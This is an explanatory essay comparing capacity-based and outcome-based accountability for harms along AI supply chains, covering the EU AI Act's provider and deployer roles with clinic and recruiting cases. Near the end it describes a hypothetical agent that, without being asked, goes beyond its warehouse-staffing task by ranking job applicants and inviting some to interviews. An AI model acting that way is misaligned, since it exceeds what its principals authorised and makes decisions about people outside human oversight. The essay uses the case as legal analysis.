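# Who should answer for harm along the AI supply chain: the party able to prevent it or the party that takes responsibility

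## The firms in an AI supply chain and two ways to place duties on them

An AI supply chain is the series of firms whose work goes into a single AI product. Training a state-of-the-art model takes data, computing power and specialist staff that few organisations can afford, so most firms that sell or use AI build on someone else's model. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives two early examples in which customers dealt with one seller but also depended on a second firm. One company sold universities exam-proctoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition, and another sold copywriting software that repackaged OpenAI's text model GPT-3.

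When such a product injures someone, lawmakers and courts have to decide which firm answers for it. Under capacity-based accountability, they place duties on the party able to prevent the harm. Under outcome-based accountability, they place duties on the party that accepted responsibility for the result, or that the law named in advance, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. The two principles often lead to the same firm. They lead to different firms when the one that promised to answer had no control over the fault, or when the one with control promised nothing and is unknown to the victim.

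### Four kinds of firm

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a medical clinic's website has a chat assistant that books appointments and answers patients' questions. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back. The reply is yes. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

Four firms helped produce that reply. A foundation developer trained a model that can produce text on almost any subject. A fine-tuner trained that model further on medical writing. An integrator built the result into an assistant, wrote the instructions that accompany every patient's question, added filters, and sold the product to three hundred clinics. The clinic, the deployer, put the assistant on its website and chose what patients could use it for.

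| Firm | What it can change | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation developer | The general model's training; who gets access, and on what terms | Its own tests and training data | What the clinic uses the assistant for; what happened to the patient |
| Fine-tuner | The further training; the choice of starting model | How the model behaved before and after its own work | The original training data; the finished product's instructions and setting |
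| Integrator | Instructions, filters, warnings; which clinics may buy | Complaints, and often transcripts, from all its clinics | Why the model behaves as it does; how each clinic's staff rely on it |
| Deployer | Whether to use the assistant, for which questions, with what human backup | Its patients and their injuries | The model and its tests; often the names of the firms beyond the integrator |

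A foundation developer's control over access depends on how it distributes its model. If it runs the model on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet, it can revise the model, add a filter or cut off a customer at any time. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy and run them, and the developer permanently loses most of that control. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a provider selling software as a service keeps control after deployment, although providers make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend.

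Real chains are more complicated than this. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, count six groups of participants, including the suppliers of data and computing infrastructure and the people who use the product. One company often fills several roles. A hospital group with its own engineers may be both integrator and deployer, and a foundation developer that sells its own chatbot to the public fills most of the roles itself.

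The word "deployer" regularly causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the technology industry, it often means the firm that turns a model into a live product, here the integrator. In the EU's AI Act, which attaches legal duties to its role labels, it means an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The draft Act called this party the "user", which was more confusing because most people would take that to mean the patient. Below, "deployer" always has the Act's meaning, so it refers to the clinic.

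### The accountability horizon

A firm generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. Past that point, it may be unable to find out who else takes part or where the data goes. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The clinic knows the integrator and may have seen the foundation developer's name in a contract, but it has probably never heard of the fine-tuner. The foundation developer may have many thousands of customers and no particular reason to know that one of them sells to clinics.

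A complete list of names would help only a little. Judging the risk of the warfarin answer requires information from upstream about how often the model gets drug interactions wrong, and information from downstream that patients on blood thinners are asking it such questions late at night with no nurse on duty. Models also change, so a clinic that tested its assistant in March may be running a different version in June. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor knows enough about both production and deployment, or has enough control over them, to assess or reduce the risks reliably. They therefore consider risk management arguably the wrong basis for regulating these chains.

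That last step seems too strong. Their argument rests on how cloud services work, and they don't count how often it holds. A firm with partial information can still act on it. For example, the integrator can notice that patients keep typing in drug names without understanding how the model was trained.

After an accident, the same division makes responsibility hard to prove. Beatriz Botero Arcila argues in a report for Mozilla, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Liability Along Value Chain* (2025), that the number of actors makes it hard to know what each one's responsibilities should be and how each contributed to an output. One accident may result from several separate mistakes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a case in which one company supplies data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user then causes harm.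 It finds that each party's proportional contribution is difficult to prove under existing doctrine. Part of the reason is technical. Hopkins and colleagues explain that different inputs to a model can lead to the same output, so an investigator cannot trace a bad reply to a unique source.

The division also affects how people inside the chain behave. Engineers build software in modules so that nobody has to understand every part. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this practice breaks up the knowledge people would need to feel responsible, and they say that thinking about harm is not their job.

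Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when no single party meets the usual conditions for moral responsibility. An essay on the Blog of the APA, *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), follows Matthew Da Silva in listing those conditions as causal control, relevant knowledge and reasonable alternatives. The essay's own view is that they do not disappear because several actors took part. Negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness, has a similar structure. A claimant has to show that the same defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care against it. If the clinic knew what patients were typing in but only the integrator could change the filter, a claim against either would be hard to make, because neither firm had both the knowledge and the control.

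How often they do meet depends largely on how one describes the danger. Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) borrows from system safety, an engineering approach that treats accidents as products of how people, technology and organisations interact. The paper recommends that courts stop looking for the technical cause of one aberrant output and examine the conditions that made it dangerous, including what the system lets people do, the context of use and how the organisations work together. Different firms can then foresee different parts of the hazard and take different kinds of care. In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser applies the idea to companion chatbots. He argues that nobody could have predicted a particular harmful message, but that emotional dependency is not hard to foresee, because computer scientists have known since the 1960s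 that people attribute personality to very simple conversational programs.

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the opposite premise, that AI systems make unusual errors people cannot foresee and that this "foreseeability gap" causes many of the hard problems in fitting AI into tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The two positions are closer than they look, because although no one could have foreseen the exact sentence about ibuprofen, anyone selling an assistant to clinics could have foreseen that patients would ask it about their medicines and that some answers would be wrong. Fraser and Suzor's approach works well for broad hazards like this. It helps less when the kind of failure is new, and it cannot help when one firm foresaw the hazard and only another could act, so in those cases the law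 needs some other reason to choose a firm.

### Duties for the party able to prevent the harm

Capacity-based accountability places duties on the party able to prevent the harm, and heavier duties the better or more cheaply it can do so. The moral version of the idea comes from David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford. His *Distributing responsibilities* (Miller, 2001) asks who has a special duty to put a bad situation right. One answer he examines is the capacity principle, which assigns such duties to agents according to their ability to discharge them. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) illustrates the intuition with a child drowning off a crowded beach, where the duty to go in seems to fall most heavily on the best swimmer.

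The older, economic version comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed that accident law should minimise the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. One way to do so is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have avoided the accident at least expense. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents they would prevent.

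To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in the clinic case wrong answers about drugs cause €600,000 of harm a year across the three hundred clinics, or €2,000 per clinic. The foundation developer could remove the problem by retraining its model for €5 million a year. The integrator could build a filter that passes every drug question to a pharmacist, for €90,000 a year. Or each clinic could pay a nurse €8,000 a year to check the replies before patients see them, which comes to €2.4 million in total. Only the filter costs less than the harm it prevents, so the integrator is the cheapest cost avoider. Now suppose that only ten clinics had bought the product. Ten nurses would cost €80,000, making the clinics the cheapest avoiders, but the expected harm would be only €20,000, so neither the nurses nor the filter would be worth paying for. The right firm to hold responsible can therefore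 change with the number of clinics that buy the product, even if the technology stays the same.

Courts rarely have such numbers. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore recommended an easier test, which is to identify the party in the best position to compare the costs of the accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. Because this requires no finding of carelessness, it was a test for strict liability. But it works only if one party has both information and control, so the accountability horizon is a problem for this test too.

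European data protection law already applies something like the capacity principle. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has held that several firms in one chain can each be a "controller" of personal data, each responsible within its own "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

Miller recognised that "capacity" is a difficult term because it covers both how effective a rescuer is and how heavy a burden the rescue places on him. In the passage that Ballivian quotes, the strongest swimmer is also fearful, and Miller doubts that a slightly stronger swimmer must go in if the burden on him is far greater. Ballivian replies that this burden has nothing to do with capacity. He thinks someone who will ruin his work clothes is just as able to save the child as someone in a swimsuit, and just as obliged to. That may be right for a child on a beach, where any reasonable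 burden is trivial beside a life, but it is much less plausible for firms that take precautions every day and have to choose among them. In the clinic case, the foundation developer can prevent the harm most effectively but at the highest cost. A regulator who looked only at effectiveness would demand €5 million of retraining where a €90,000 filter would do. Calabresi's test at least makes the trade-off between effectiveness and cost explicit.

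The principle also assigns duties by present ability, regardless of how firms came to have it. If one integrator has spent heavily on a safety team and can catch most drug questions, while its rival has spent nothing and can catch none, the careful firm bears heavier duties. *The Foreseeability Paradox (2026)* raises a related worry, arguing that whether anyone can foresee an AI harm largely depends on how diligent the system's creators are, and that they currently have little incentive to be diligent. A firm that never tests its model for drug interactions can later argue, truthfully, that it did not know. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* lists a lack of reasonable foreseeability among the defences that might shield an AI's creators altogether.

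A fairly good reply is to measure a firm's capacity by what it could have acquired with reasonable effort. Negligence law does this when a court considers what a defendant ought to have known. The remedy in *The Foreseeability Paradox* is of this type, since it bases responsibility on how responsibly each actor behaved given its knowledge of the system's tendencies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would go further and shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. Both proposals discourage firms from remaining ignorant. They also depart somewhat from capacity in the plain sense, because a firm may have to answer for harm it could not have prevented at the time.

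*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, a philosophical article on duties to rescue, argues that those who can help must take up the slack when others fail to do their part, but are wronged in doing so, a wrong it calls "burden dumping". This argument fits supply chains well. In legal terms, a careful firm left with the heavier load should act first and then have a claim against the firms that did not act.

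### Duties for the party that answers for the result

Under outcome-based accountability, duties fall on the party that agreed to answer for the result or was assigned to do so in advance, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. The best-known argument that this is fair comes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré. In "Responsibility and Luck" (1988), he argued that people are responsible for the outcomes of what they do even when bad luck played a part. He called this outcome responsibility and compared acting to placing a bet. A person takes the credit when things turn out well, often with luck's help, and must accept the loss when they turn out badly. Honoré considered this fair because someone with ordinary abilities wins more often than they lose over a lifetime.

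In Honoré's defence of outcome responsibility, the bet is fair only for people with a general ability to succeed at that sort of activity. They must usually be able to avoid such accidents, even if they could not have avoided the particular one. A competent integrator meets this condition, but a two-doctor clinic that bought an AI assistant on a salesman's word may not. Outcome responsibility therefore still requires some capacity, assessed for the activity as a whole.

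Miller adopted the term "outcome responsibility" and added a second, "remedial responsibility." According to Akhtar's (2009) review of *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, the first is responsibility for the results of one's decisions and actions, and the second is the duty to put a situation right. Outcome responsibility often creates remedial responsibility. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, uses this reasoning to defend the "polluter pays" principle, arguing that because we are agents who affect our surroundings, we should receive the benefits of what we do and also pay for the damage. A person who did nothing wrong may still owe compensation. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, quotes Miller's example of a driver who damages someone's car while rushing a third person to hospital.

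But remedial responsibility can also rest on other links to the victim. Akhtar gives Miller's list of these as moral responsibility, causal responsibility, benefit from the harm, capacity and community, so capacity is one ground among several. The list rests on the conviction, quoted by the philosopher Thom Brooks, that we must hold somebody responsible for relieving suffering that can be remedied.

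Miller draws another distinction that may matter more for the law, between identifying responsibility and assigning it. Identifying responsibility means finding out who meets the conditions for it. Assigning responsibility means deciding that someone will bear the costs, whether or not they meet those conditions. Such a decision can be justified or unjustified, but not correct or incorrect. Outcome-based accountability mostly assigns responsibility. If a statute requires the integrator to pay, the integrator can argue that the assignment is unjustified, but it cannot refute the assignment by proving it did nothing wrong, because the assignment does not depend on fault.

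A firm can come to answer for a result by three routes, which in the clinic case may lead to three different firms.

- **Its own undertaking.** The integrator may have promised the clinics, in its contract, to cover any claim over the assistant's answers. Consent makes this the easiest route to justify. It also reaches only as far as the promise, and the patient was not a party to the contract.
- **Legal assignment.** A legislature or court names the party, usually by its role, as when employers answer for the wrongs of their employees. The clinic might answer simply because it offered the advice. No consent is necessary, so the justification has to come from elsewhere, for instance that the party is easy for victims to find or able to insure.
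- **Profit from the activity.** Whoever takes the gains of a risky business should bear its losses. This resembles the benefit link on Miller's list but is not quite the same, since no firm gained from the patient's bleeding. They gained from running the service that carried the risk.

Profit is the least settled of these grounds. If the foundation developer receives a few euros a month from each clinic, its share of the profit from this assistant is tiny, although it may be by far the richest firm in the chain. A rule based on profit from the product would place most of the liability on the integrator. A rule based on overall wealth would shift it to the developer, but that rule assigns liability by ability to pay rather than by profit from the product.

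A serious objection to outcome-based accountability is that it may burden people who could do nothing to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), a study of accidents in automated systems such as the reactor at Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a therapist who oversees several chatbots at once and must take over whenever one produces an output on a list of red flags. The therapist has no real power over what the chatbots produce but is responsible when something goes wrong. A commentary in Harvard's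 JOLT Digest argues that if a law requires human oversight that people cannot reliably perform, the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" for defects in the system.

Elish's cases are evidence against assigning responsibility to the nearest human being after the accident. They are much weaker evidence against naming a firm beforehand, because a firm that knows it will have to answer for harm can insure, raise its price, demand better terms from suppliers or decline the business. A nurse on the evening shift can do none of these. This argument is weaker for smaller firms. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers offer most customers standard, take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A small clinic that cannot negotiate, or learn anything about the model, is in much the same position as the nurse.

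The other objection is that the answerable party may be unable to pay. An integrator with twelve employees can promise to cover every claim and go bankrupt at the first large one, leaving the patient with a judgment she can't collect. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. The law can require firms to carry insurance, or it can impose joint and several liability, which lets the patient recover her whole loss from any responsible firm. Another option is a common fund. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to the American vaccine injury fund, where about six in ten awards come from settlements that leave open whether the vaccine was the cause, and treats such funds as a complement to fault-based liability. A fund solves the victim's problems of proof and payment, but it gives firms little reason to be careful unless riskier firms pay more into it.

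Steinhoff criticises joint liability on philosophical grounds. Miller had argued that when a mob wrecks a neighbourhood and nobody can work out individual shares, the starting point should be that all the rioters are equally responsible. Steinhoff thinks this "sacrifices moral standards to administrative convenience". He argues that if one of two identical twins committed a murder and no one can tell which, it does not follow that both are guilty. He allows that ignorance about shares can sometimes justify assigning equal responsibility, as long as nobody confuses that with actually being responsible. That concession may be all a legislature needs for compensation, particularly if the firm that pays can recover from the others afterwards. Unlike the patient, firms in a chain have contracts and records they can use to sort out shares among themselves.

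### Preventing harm and paying for it

A preventive duty sets out what a firm must do before anyone is harmed, and liability determines who pays afterwards. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish prevention from three responses to harm that is under way or has already happened: recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, and reparation compensates for it. The same firm may not be the best choice for all four.

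An example in the philosopher Stephanie Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* shows why. Five teenagers who do odd jobs together are carrying a bookcase down some stairs. One of them, Tim, is chatting and not watching his feet. He stumbles, and the bookcase slides down and breaks a child's foot. While the child lies trapped, each teenager should lift as hard as they can, so capacity alone determines what each must do. But Collins argues that Tim should pay the medical bill if he alone was careless, and that splitting it by ability to pay would create a moral hazard, because the teenagers would have less reason to be careful if their friends would share the bill.

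Her example moves from capacity to fault, so it gives only partial support to outcome-based accountability, which does not depend on fault. It does show that the reason for requiring a firm to act can differ from the reason for making it pay. A preventive duty is useless if it falls on a firm that cannot carry it out. Ordering the clinic to retrain the model, for example, would prevent nothing. For liability, the victim has to be able to find the firm, the firm needs money or insurance, and the prospect of paying should lead somebody to take more care. A firm with no control over the model can meet all of these requirements if it has enough bargaining power over the firms that do.

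The two cannot be fully separated, because the expectation of paying is itself a reason to prevent. Calabresi's whole scheme relies on that. An integrator that must compensate every injured patient will build the €90,000 filter without an order from a regulator, provided it is solvent and knows about the risk. Where firms are judgment-proof, or where the harm takes years to appear, liability alone is a weak incentive and direct duties have more work to do. (How firms adjust their own spending on safety when a rule binds only one of them is a separate question, and the answer can be perverse.)

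The two kinds of duty also differ in number. Preventive duties can be divided among many firms, each responsible for a part. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, advises policymakers to assign distinct responsibilities to the appropriate actor in each chain. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want each layer to be accountable for its own contribution, with documentation and certificates passing down the chain. An injured patient gains little from dividing responsibility this way. If four firms each answer for a quarter of the harm, she has to win four lawsuits and obtain technical evidence for each.

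Firms can carry out some preventive duties even if they cannot prevent the harm themselves. The foundation developer can disclose how often its model errs on drug interactions, and the clinic can report injuries up the chain. Cobbe and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks like those in banking, through which a provider would learn something about what its customers intend, though perhaps only one or two steps along the chain. These measures would not have stopped the reply about ibuprofen, but they would have given the integrator, which could have stopped it, a reason to look for the problem.

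## The EU AI Act: duties attached to roles that can change hands

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and consists almost entirely of preventive duties. Authorities can fine a firm that breaks them or take its product off the market, but a patient who wants compensation has to rely on other law. The duties attach to roles, and a firm can change roles unintentionally, for example by putting its own logo on software it bought.

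How much the Act requires of a firm depends mainly on what the AI is for. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as one in two ways. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, among them education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The clinic's chat assistant is probably not high-risk if it only books appointments, but if it is sold to advise patients about their medicines, it may well be a medical device that needs outside assessment.

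### What each role owes

Three of the four firms in the clinic's chain have a role under the Act. The foundation developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the integrator is usually the provider of an AI system, and the clinic is the deployer. The fine-tuner has no role of its own and becomes a provider only if it changes the model enough.

| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
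| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | In addition, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Same dates |
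| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness; run a quality management system; complete a conformity assessment before sale; register the system; correct faults | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions; appoint competent overseers; monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk; report serious incidents; keep logs for at least six months; tell the people affected | Same dates as for Article 16 |

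Articles 53 and 55 fit capacity-based accountability closely. Only the foundation developer can document how it trained the model, or test it before anyone builds on it. The developer can do both without knowing about the clinic, so the accountability horizon matters less here than elsewhere. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An integrator that does not receive the information it is due can complain to the Commission, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

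The definition that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Article 16* describes the provider of a high-risk system as a firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A company that commissioned all the code from others is therefore the provider if the system carries its name. This is closer to outcome-based accountability, since the duties fall on the firm that presents itself as the maker. That firm has to ensure that the whole system complies, including any part that comes from a model it cannot inspect.

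Deployers' duties again depend on what they are able to do. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must make sure that input data are relevant and representative only as far as it controls them, and it must keep logs only if it has them. The people it appoints to oversee the system must have competence, training, authority and support. This requirement partly addresses Elish's worry about operators who are blamed for machines they can't control, but it can't ensure that a nurse with authority to overrule the assistant has time to read its replies.

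The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. An October 2026 update to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

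Article 25, which sets out when the provider role passes to another party, is among the postponed provisions. No authority has enforced it yet, so any assessment must rely on the text and hypothetical cases. Many systems will also remain exempt after the deadline. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a CV filter by then, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to keep an old design even when a change would make it safer.

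### Three ways to become the provider

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, covers any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party. Such a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Article 16, if it does any of the following:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
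- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The firm that first marketed the system then ceases to be the provider of that specific system.

The rebranding rule is the most purely outcome-based of these. A staffing agency that sells a vendor's CV filter as its own becomes the provider, even if it has no engineers and no access to the code. Honoré's bet can justify this, because the agency gains customers by appearing to be the maker and can fairly bear the losses too. The rule also makes it easier for customers and authorities to identify who is responsible. Article 25(3) applies the same idea to manufacturers whose products contain an AI safety component marketed under the manufacturer's name.

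However, the rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. The agency and the vendor can plainly agree between themselves who will do the work. It is much less clear whether the agency can also use the contract to turn away an inspector. If it can, an outsider can learn very little from the name on the product about who has to answer.

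The rule on substantial modification comes closer to placing duties on the party able to prevent harm. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check before sale that a system meets the high-risk requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose the assessment covered. A firm that makes such a change knows what it did, could have tested the result, and could have left the system alone.

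But the modifier becomes responsible for the whole system, including parts it did not change. A retailer that adds video analysis to a CV filter also becomes answerable for how the filter ranks written applications. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes, however, that under the EU's general handbook on product rules, a firm need not repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that the change did not affect.

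When a firm changes an AI system's purpose, its duties rest partly on its ability to prevent harm and partly on its having taken responsibility. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool may not alter the software at all. It is the only party certain to know that the tool now ranks job applicants, and it can decide not to use the chatbot that way. It usually cannot find out why the model prefers some CVs to others, but the law makes it answer for both the use and the model's behaviour in that use. This seems defensible, because otherwise every supplier of a general chatbot would have to comply with the rules for hiring, credit and policing in case a customer planned one of those uses.

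The burden on a small firm can be severe. Suppose the integrator sold its assistant to clinics only for booking appointments, and a clinic with two doctors rewrote the instructions so that it would answer questions about medicines. If that made the assistant a high-risk medical device, the clinic would become its provider and would have to run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment. Few clinics could do either, so the rule would mainly deter them from making such changes. That deterrence may be the rule's greatest benefit to the patient on warfarin.

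### What the first provider still owes

A firm that takes over the provider role cannot comply if it knows nothing about how the system works. Article 25(2) therefore requires the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes handing over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

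In effect, the law first chooses which firm is answerable and then tries to give it the ability to prevent harm. If a vendor knows that its filter marks down candidates who have gaps in their employment, it must tell a retailer that has taken over as provider and let the retailer test for the problem. The duty covers only known failure modes, so a vendor that never examined the effect of employment gaps has nothing to disclose. This rewards ignorance, as *The Foreseeability Paradox* describes.

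The first provider may also not know that it owes anyone help. CERRE finds that a firm that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider, and notes that a supplier with many customers may be unable to monitor every use. CERRE also wanted guidance on which documents and what technical access the first provider should offer. The amended text, published after CERRE's paper, answers part of that question but leaves open how much a provider can withhold as a trade secret, because Article 25(5) still protects confidential information.

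The first provider owes no cooperation under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. This wording fits only a change of purpose, since a firm that rebrands or modifies a high-risk system starts with one that is already high-risk. A customer who ignores the specification still becomes the provider, but gets no help from the first provider under that paragraph.

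The exemption has a reasonable basis, since the maker of a meeting-summary tool never set out to support hiring decisions and may never have tested its product on a CV. But suppliers can make the declaration in one sentence. If suppliers of general assistants all include it in their standard terms, the firms that know most about how these systems fail will seldom have to share that knowledge under Article 25(2). CERRE asks whether suppliers should back such a restriction with technical safeguards. It would be better if they had to, at least where blocking the use is practicable. If a supplier could block requests to rank job applicants but only forbids them in its terms, it leaves its customers with the risk of a harm it could have prevented.

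Article 25(4) may partly offset the exemption. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully. The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of supplied items. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not.

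Article 25(4) has no exemption equivalent to the one in Article 25(2). CERRE considers it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use could still owe cooperation under Article 25(4) when a customer builds its system into a high-risk product. Read literally, the provision could require this, but a customer in breach of the supplier's terms seems unlikely to get the supplier to sign a second agreement promising assistance. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. A foundation developer that makes a declaration under Article 25(2) still has a separate duty under Article 53 to inform firms that build on its model, so an integrator should at least receive general documentation.

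### CERRE's recruiting examples

CERRE applies these rules to a set of recruiting cases. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. They have an interest in narrow duties for suppliers, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for the paper's contents. The cases are still useful because they move gradually from a deliberate choice to use AI in hiring to a situation in which nobody made that choice.

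In the clearest case, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a CV filter on it. The filter sends a job description and a batch of CVs to the chat system with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Although the company hasn't changed the chat system, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general tool a purpose listed in Annex III. Both principles support this result, because the company chose the purpose, wrote the prompt, and can test the filter on past applications before using it on new ones.

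Suppose the company instead gives the chat system to all its employees as a general assistant. The HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. It raises the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions but grade the answers themselves. A low threshold for becoming a provider could turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, while a high one would let an employer get much of the effect of a CV filter through individual queries, without any of the duties attached to one.

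Article 6(3) exempts systems from most high-risk duties if they only perform a preparatory task, pose no significant risk and do not profile people. A plain summary of one CV might qualify. A comparison of named candidates is harder to call preparatory, because a recruiter with two hundred applications may read the comparison and skip the CVs.

The employer is the party able to prevent harm here, because it can either tell its HR staff to stop or buy them a purpose-built tool. But a provider's duties make sense only for a product with a design to assess, and this employer has only a habit among its staff. The deployer's duties in Article 26, such as competent oversight and telling candidates about the AI, would fit much better, but they apply only if the system is high-risk.

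In CERRE's next case, the software is already high-risk. A retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance records to its inputs, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

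Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the unmodified system for every job it advertises, or regularly retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift the results for different demographic groups. It might also adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page. In each case, much depends on what the vendor foresaw in its original assessment. CERRE observes that this gives vendors a strategic choice: a vendor with a broad assessment covers many of its customers' later changes and remains the provider, while a narrow assessment makes it more likely that a customer's adjustment will make the customer the provider. The vendor, which has the most expertise, can therefore influence which firm will have to answer for harm before it sells the system.

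In another variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its product with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the product's predictions. The retailer has done nothing, and the vendor remains the provider. Whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment depends, again, on whether the original one provided for such an update. Leaving the provider's duties with the vendor is sensible as far as it goes, because the vendor chose the new model and can compare it with the old one before release.

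The Act's approach would work less well if the foundation developer updated its model on its own servers without changing the name, because the vendor's product would change without any decision by the vendor. On a literal reading, the developer might even become the provider of the recruiting system, as a third party that had substantially modified it, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. A written agreement requiring the developer to give notice and keep the old version available for a time would address the problem more directly.

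A hospital example in the same paper shows that a safe change by one firm can cause problems in another firm's system. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and three others, from different vendors, use its score directly or indirectly to advise on anaesthetic doses, set alarm thresholds on the ward and manage beds. The vendor of the risk estimator recalibrates it on a larger population, within a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The alarm system now receives scores outside the range its vendor tested, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. All this can happen without a substantial modification to any of the four systems. Only the hospital can see the whole arrangement, and it is merely the deployer of each system.

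The hardest case is an agent, a system that plans and uses other software with little supervision. Suppose a company asks one to reduce overtime in its warehouse. The agent finds that some shifts are understaffed, opens a folder of old job applications, ranks the applicants and invites six of them to interviews. It is now doing recruitment, a high-risk area, although nobody assigned it that task. CERRE concludes that the change-of-purpose rule is poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

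According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) extend the classification rules to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps determine whether an agent is high-risk, but does not by itself determine who its provider is.

The company and the agent's supplier each had some capacity to prevent the harm. The company could have denied the agent access to the applications folder, and the supplier could have designed the agent to stop and ask before making decisions about people. It would be reasonable to assign each of them a duty in advance to take that precaution. If responsibility shifts only when somebody changes the system's purpose, the company will tend to be held responsible after the event, or nobody will be.

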